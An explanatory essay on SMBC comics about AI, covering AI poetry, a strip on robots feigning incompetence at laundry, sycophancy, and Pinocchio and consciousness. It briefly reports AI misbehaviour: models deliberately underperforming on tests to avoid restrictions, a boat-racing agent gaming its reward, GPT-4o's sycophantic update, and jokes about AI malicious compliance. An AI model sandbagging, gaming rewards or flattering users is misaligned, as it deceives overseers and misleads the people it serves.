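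He called the Latin sermon "a bland 7th-grade 5-paragraph theology essay", a complaint about quality that a later model might well resolve. His other objection, that a sermon has to be inspired in the religious sense as well as the ordinary one, would be harder to resolve. If he is right, a text could be as good as any bishop's and still not be a sermon, because nobody prayed over it, though a congregation that only wants a decent twenty-minute talk on Sunday may not mind.

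In the hovertext of a strip from some time between July 2024 and December 2025, Weinersmith jokes that anyone who thinks AI endangers poets should first prove the existence of "a poetry journal with more readers than contributors". The panels have no transcript, but the title of the Language Log post that reproduces them, *The humanities as preparation for the End Times*, suggests a use for humanities graduates after a catastrophe.

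The hovertext is phrased like a mathematician's challenge, which a single example would meet. The post offers PennSound, an archive of recorded poetry at the University of Pennsylvania. Its Facebook page has about 4,500 followers, and the archive lists 717 poets, seven editors and six student staff, which makes roughly six followers for each person involved. But as the post concedes, PennSound isn't exactly a journal, and following a Facebook page takes much less effort than reading a poem.

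The joke's premise is that AI could take only readers from poets, and most poets have none to lose. But poets also compete for publication, prizes and teaching jobs, which are scarce however few people read the results. In July 2023 the poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram announced on Twitter that they had won a prize for *A Black Story May Contain Sensitive Content*, a collection made with language models. The announcement angered other poets, according to Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad*. Bertram had been experimenting with such models since 2018 and had laboriously trained one for the collection, so making it took much more work than entering a prompt. The dispute was about who deserved the prize, so the size of the book's readership made little difference to it.

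Submissions written with AI make work for editors, who have to read each one before rejecting it. Jenny Chu, who edits a literary magazine in her spare time, wrote in a comment on Language Log's *More AI humor* (2024) that the ones she received were grammatical and in decent enough poetic form, but that she had not been tempted to publish any of them. She was judging the models of early 2024, and later ones may do better. An AI poem sent to a journal adds a would-be contributor but no reader, so AI is likely to worsen the ratio in Weinersmith's joke.

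### Weinersmith's own views

Weinersmith has said little on record about AI, AI art or the use of comics as training data. His hovertexts are often written in the first person, but they are jokes. In the one for SMBC's *Paradox* (2026), published on 27 September, the speaker claims to have been "siding with machines since well before they were about to annihilate us". Neither *Paradox* nor *Reactions* has an author's note about AI below it. He comes closest to giving an opinion in the bonus panel of the terminal strip, where he draws himself taking the heckler's side, though he demands only the return of a weblog.

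Other webcartoonists have spoken much more plainly. Dorothy Gambrell drew a comic about discovering that her work had been used to train the image generator Midjourney, and discussed it with Hongsdusit (2024) in *What Happens When Your Art Is Used to Train AI*. David Revoy had for years given his art away online at full resolution, with the layers that show how he built each picture, which made it convenient training material. People now tell him that his style looks like AI. In *Frequent A.I Questions*, he answers, "It's the reverse: AI took my style." He doesn't use AI, and he records every step of his drawing because people constantly accuse him of using it.

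The paper *Humor in Pixels* (2025) uses 2,800 comics from seven series, including SMBC, *Peanuts*, *Garfield* and xkcd, to test whether AI models that handle both images and text understand the jokes. The researchers sorted the humour into eight styles, including puns, sarcasm and exaggeration. They say they used the comics only for annotation and analysis, not to train a model, and that they will delete them when the study is over.

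## Strips on how AI systems behave and whether they have minds

### Robots that won't fold laundry

On 12 June 2026 SMBC ran a one-panel strip whose joke is that AI is only pretending to be bad at housework. A man makes a harmless-seeming remark, apparently about the chores AI can't manage, and a woman stops him with something like "Wait a goddamned minute." The hovertext reads, "Once I realized this, all those inept AI laundry-folding videos became hilarious." Somebody, presumably a machine, also uses the word "meatbag" in the strip or its bonus panel. No fuller transcript exists. Liberman (2026) named the old puzzle behind the joke in *More on Moravec's Paradox*.

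The roboticist Hans Moravec described the puzzle in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already play checkers or take intelligence tests about as well as an adult, but nobody could give them the eyesight and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that animals have been seeing, grasping and keeping their balance for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so automatic that people don't notice how much work their brains are doing. Written mathematics is a few thousand years old, and people do it slowly and consciously. So a task can feel hard because it is new to our species, even if it takes little computation. Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *the jig is up* (2026), a personal blog post, discusses the same puzzle and also attributes it to the limits of "disembodied cognition", or thought that never had a body to learn with.

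Laundry is an example of the hidden work. Six numbers describe how a rigid box is placed, three for where it is and three for which way it is turned. A crumpled shirt can take endless shapes, a camera can't see most of it, and it changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

Evolution is probably only part of the explanation. Conversation also comes easily to people and was hard for computers for decades, yet language models can now do it without bodies. They learned from an enormous amount of writing, and nobody had a comparable record of what hands do and feel while folding a shirt.

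Many people know the strip's rival explanation from home. Drew Gibson, a commenter on Language Log, compared the AI to a lazy male partner who is obviously intelligent enough to do chores but acts incompetent until the woman he lives with stops asking. The woman in the strip recognises the trick at once because she has seen it so often. Another commenter, MattF, had shared a college apartment with four people, one of whom claimed not to know how to wash dishes.

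Other readers interpreted the joke differently. Philip Taylor thought that the AI was hiding its abilities because it preferred more challenging problems. Jonathan Smith thought it more likely that AI systems would consider care work beneath them. Perfect for Roquefort Cheese pictured a teenage prodigy too clever for its own good. JPL couldn't work out the joke, and suggested a robot that is told to change a baby's diaper, says it doesn't know how, and rolls a joint. Gibson's reading fits best because it explains why the woman is the one who catches on. A snobbish AI might openly refuse to do the laundry, but the videos are hilarious only if the AI is pretending to fumble.

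A commenter called Gav said the strip faintly echoed "Descartes' monkeys". In a 1646 letter, Descartes mentioned a belief that monkeys can talk but keep quiet so that nobody will make them work. The strip's theory is almost exactly the same.

The woman's inference has a weak point when applied to real machines. A husband who does the household accounts but says he can't load a dishwasher is one person, so his skill at the first casts doubt on his excuse for the second. But "AI" is many separate programs. KevinM teased, "Come on, AI, when you wanted to you solved protein folding", but the program that predicts protein shapes has no hands, and its success isn't evidence of whether a different program is faking its trouble with a towel.

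As of late 2026, robots can fold ordinary garments, but it is harder for them to do it quickly and reliably in a house they have never seen. In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded fifty towels in fifty attempts, taking about 25 minutes per towel. In October 2024, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that emptied a dryer, took the clothes to a table and folded them. The cartoonist who writes New York Cartoons was unimpressed by a $20,000 humanoid robot that was supposed to fold laundry and took over a minute to fetch water from five feet away. The description matches NEO, which the company 1X put on sale in October 2025, with remote human operators to help with chores it hadn't learned. SMBC's 2019 strip about Hell has a similar arrangement.

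Researchers have found in experiments that some language models deliberately do worse on a test after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on them.

The strip also suggests an answer to a widespread online complaint that AI does the art and writing while people do the laundry and dishes. In the strip, the AI arranged this itself, whereas most people who repeat the complaint blame the companies that chose what to build. TRC's podcast episode *Why Can't AI Do Laundry and Dishes?* discusses the complaint and the history of housework, including how much less time housework takes than it used to.

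Liberman added that the strip might help explain the "work-to-rule 'efficiency'" of AI in human resources. Workers who work to rule do exactly what their contracts require and nothing else, which can halt an office without anybody disobeying. Seven weeks later, on 2 August, *Prompt* (Weinersmith, 2026) made a similar joke in its hovertext, "Hope you like malicious compliance!" Malicious compliance means following an instruction to the letter in order to defeat its purpose. The panels have no transcript, but a prompt is the instruction a user types to an AI, so the joke is probably about a machine that does exactly what somebody typed.

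Real AI systems often follow instructions literally but defeat their purpose, without any malice. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. It scored more points than human players. The designers wanted the program to race, but they had rewarded it for points.

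### An AI that hugs back

The AI in the strip of 23 July 2026 can't stop caring. According to the hovertext, the worst thing is that whenever you yell at it, "it acknowledges your suffering and tries to hug you". Laura Morland, a Language Log reader, apparently quotes one line of the dialogue, "Nothing is alien to my affection", which is the only line on record.

That line adapts one by the Roman playwright Terence, usually translated as "I am human, and I think nothing human is alien to me," which people tend to quote as a noble sentiment. In the play, a man says it to a neighbour who has just asked why he is meddling in other people's business, so it suits a machine that won't leave its user alone.

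Morland also wrote that programmers should deal with chatbots' claims to have feelings "after zeroing out their ambition". She may have been referring to the strip's plot, in which case somebody in it has made an AI safe by removing its ambition and now has to live with the result. Liberman's remark in the same post about linguists taking jobs in AI alignment would fit this reading, but the reading is a guess based on two asides.

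Her own complaint was about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with or soothe its user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. She feared that constant praise for our "original" ideas would make us unable to deal with real people, who don't offer it. The cause of sycophancy is fairly well understood. The human raters who teach chatbots to sound confident also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

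OpenAI had a public case of this in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. Users had posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans and congratulated somebody who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few of OpenAI's testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it relied on the good results.

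GPT-4o became sycophantic because it gave people what they rewarded, at least in the moment, but the person yelling in the hovertext would presumably give the strip's AI a thumbs-down. A model that learned only from this user would soon stop hugging, so the strip's AI must reflect either other people's tastes or a fixed idea of kindness. Whether the hug counts as sycophancy depends on why the user is yelling. Acknowledging the suffering may be the right response to somebody in distress, but if the AI has just deleted a week's work, it is offering sympathy instead of an explanation.

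Morland doubted that companies would fix the problem, because they could make money from people's attachment to chatbots. The GPT-4o episode only partly supports her, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether that August, so many users protested at losing a companion that it quickly restored the model for paying customers.

In several hovertexts, people flatter the machines. In one from September 2024, the speaker is "Hoping I can get a duchy after the robot revolution." The speaker in *Paradox*, from September 2026, claims to have sided with the machines long before they became dangerous. In the hovertext of *Wants*, somebody denies having a fetish for robot overlords. It begins with a version of "I, for one", which recalls a newsreader in a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons* who welcomes "our new insect overlords" as soon as he thinks they have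 won. There is no record of what the panels of *Wants* show. These speakers want to win favor, as courtiers do, and none of them seems to wonder whether a machine would care about flattery.

### Pinocchio and the zombies

The Pinocchio strip of 11 December 2025 is about whether there is anybody inside the machine to care. Its main line can be pieced together from two comments. Liberman wrote on Language Log that a thought balloon would be more accurate if it read "Sucks being a stochastic stimulus-response machine", and a reader, Gregory Kusnick, noted that Weinersmith had written "deterministic" instead of "stochastic". The hovertext is "Poor guy's immortal again."

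Liberman read Pinocchio as a language model and was surprised that more people hadn't made the comparison. Both are built by people, can talk, pass for human up to a point, and say things that aren't true. On this reading, the word "deterministic" is a mistake, because a deterministic machine always gives the same response to the same stimulus, while a language model picks each word by chance and can answer the same question in many ways.

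The mistake is smaller than it looks. For a given text, the network in a language model is meant to calculate the same probabilities every time, and the program uses chance only when it picks a word from them. Developers can instead make the program always pick the most probable word. Even then, the answers may vary a little because tiny rounding errors depend on how a busy server groups its users' requests, but this variation is unintended.

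Kusnick suggested that Weinersmith wrote "deterministic" because he wasn't thinking about language models. He read the strip as a joke about philosophical zombies, which have nothing to do with the kind in films. If a philosophical zombie burns its hand, it shouts and pulls the hand away, and it will describe the pain if asked, but there is no pain. The philosopher David Chalmers made zombies famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

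1. We can coherently imagine a being that is physically identical to a person, atom for atom, and has no experiences.
2. If we can coherently imagine such a being, it is possible in principle.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts about a person don't guarantee that the person is conscious, so consciousness is something further.

Daniel Dennett, who also replied to the Chinese room argument, rejected the first step. He thought that people who claim to imagine a zombie haven't imagined it in enough detail, and that a being that did everything a person's brain does would lack nothing. Other philosophers reject the second step. Somebody who knows no chemistry can imagine water that isn't H2O, even though such water is impossible.

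On Kusnick's reading, much of the joke is in the balloon, where a "stimulus-response machine" complains inwardly about having no inner life. Such a machine is a being whose behaviour can be explained without mentioning an inner life. "Deterministic" makes it sound more like a puppet, but the word isn't part of the definition of a zombie. A zombie copies a person's physics, so it is exactly as deterministic or as random as the person is.

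The hovertext allows another reading. In Carlo Collodi's novel, the puppet becomes a real boy, who will one day die, so if Pinocchio is "immortal again", he has presumably turned back into wood. The complaint in the speech balloon might then come from Pinocchio as a boy, after discovering that people are stimulus-response machines too. "Deterministic" would be the natural word for that old and gloomy view of people.

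Kusnick's reading requires fewer assumptions than the other one people proposed, because it takes the word in the speech balloon as written. He allowed that Weinersmith might have been drawing a subtle connection to AI, which Kusnick would have missed without Liberman. Kenny Easwaran, who assigns classic fiction about artificial beings in his AI literacy class, had considered including *Pinocchio* but found its issues less contemporary than those in some of the other works.

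### Doubts about human minds

SMBC had been joking about consciousness well before Pinocchio. In a strip from 18 July 2023, six weeks after God explained the universe as a language model, someone asks him what consciousness is. God calls it "just a definition thing", according to the transcript in SMBC Wiki's *Conscious*. A system could be called conscious whenever it can examine itself and make adjustments. God finds this definition clear and sensible, but complains that it includes things that don't seem to belong, such as a laptop that checks its own disk for errors and repairs them.

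The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns called Weinersmith "a man after my own heart" on the subject, assuming that he shares the view he gives God in the strip. The blogger compared the strip with the conscious semanticism of the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis. On that view, the question "Is this machine conscious?" has no answer for science to discover, because the word "conscious" is too vague to pick out one property. People can choose a precise definition and then check whether the machine meets it. If this is right, it undermines the zombie argument, which relies on there being a definite property that the zombie lacks.

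A January 2024 strip gives a more specific reason why language models aren't conscious yet, which seems to depend on boredom. The panels have no transcript, but the discussion under Language Log's *Language and consciousness* (2024) suggests the strip's theory is that language made boredom possible and consciousness evolved from there. Liberman found the theory "alarmingly persuasive". A commenter, Cervantes, objected that nobody can be bored without already being conscious. Liberman replied that animals and algorithms can rate how unexpected and how important something is and act accordingly, and that "boring" is a fair name for low scores on both. Cervantes accepted that they can make such ratings but not that they feel bored, which brought the exchange to the philosophical zombie problem.

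In the same discussion, one commenter posted four paragraphs in favour of a particular theory of consciousness. Another, Haamu, had seen the identical paragraphs on many sites over several years and concluded that the author was a bot. A third then found similar posts under the same name from 1997, long before any chatbot could have written the text, so the author was most likely a person.

The strip of 30 September 2024, the one with the duchy in its hovertext, extends that suspicion to everybody. In the transcript in SMBC Wiki's *Consciousness-7*, an unidentified speaker begins, "I don't think humans are really conscious", and calls human talk "just language use masquerading as meaning". This is the stochastic parrot criticism applied to people. The speaker imagines a scientist telling you that pions are mesons that carry the strong nuclear force between protons and neutrons. You feel you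 have learned something, and you could repeat the sentence to another scientist, who would understand it. But the speaker says you have only made noises, with no sense of the physical reality.

So far the argument is quite good, since most people use many words this way and rely on experts to know what they refer to. The speaker then extends it to every human statement, arguing that nobody has a "final" level of understanding to reach. Physics gives this some support, since physicists regard the pion story as an approximation to a deeper one about quarks and gluons. But incomplete understanding is still understanding. A physicist who can calculate how pions behave knows more than a person who can only repeat the sentence, and the speaker treats them alike.

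When the listener protests, "My feelings are real!", the doubter demands definitions of "feelings", "real" and "condition". This is a weak reply, because a person can have a toothache without being able to define it. In the bonus panel, the doubter claims to be able to adjust the listener's emotions "like a knob" with music or jokes, but being adjustable doesn't make an emotion unreal.

"Consciousness-9" makes a related joke about intelligence. Its number suggests that it came after the duchy strip. In the hovertext, the key to "real AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person at everything) is "4,000 different small AIs that hate each other". The panels have no transcript, but one reader took them to mean that humans don't have general intelligence either, only many narrow abilities.

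The computer scientist Marvin Minsky seriously proposed something similar in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which argues that intelligence comes from many small processes that are not intelligent themselves. AI researchers have also made good use of conflict. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake pictures, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A reader pointed out that this takes two networks, not 4,000. The reader who doubted general intelligence had better evidence from medicine. A brain injury can take away a person's ability to recognise faces and leave the rest of the mind largely intact, which suggests that the mind has separate parts, though not that those parts are hostile to each other.
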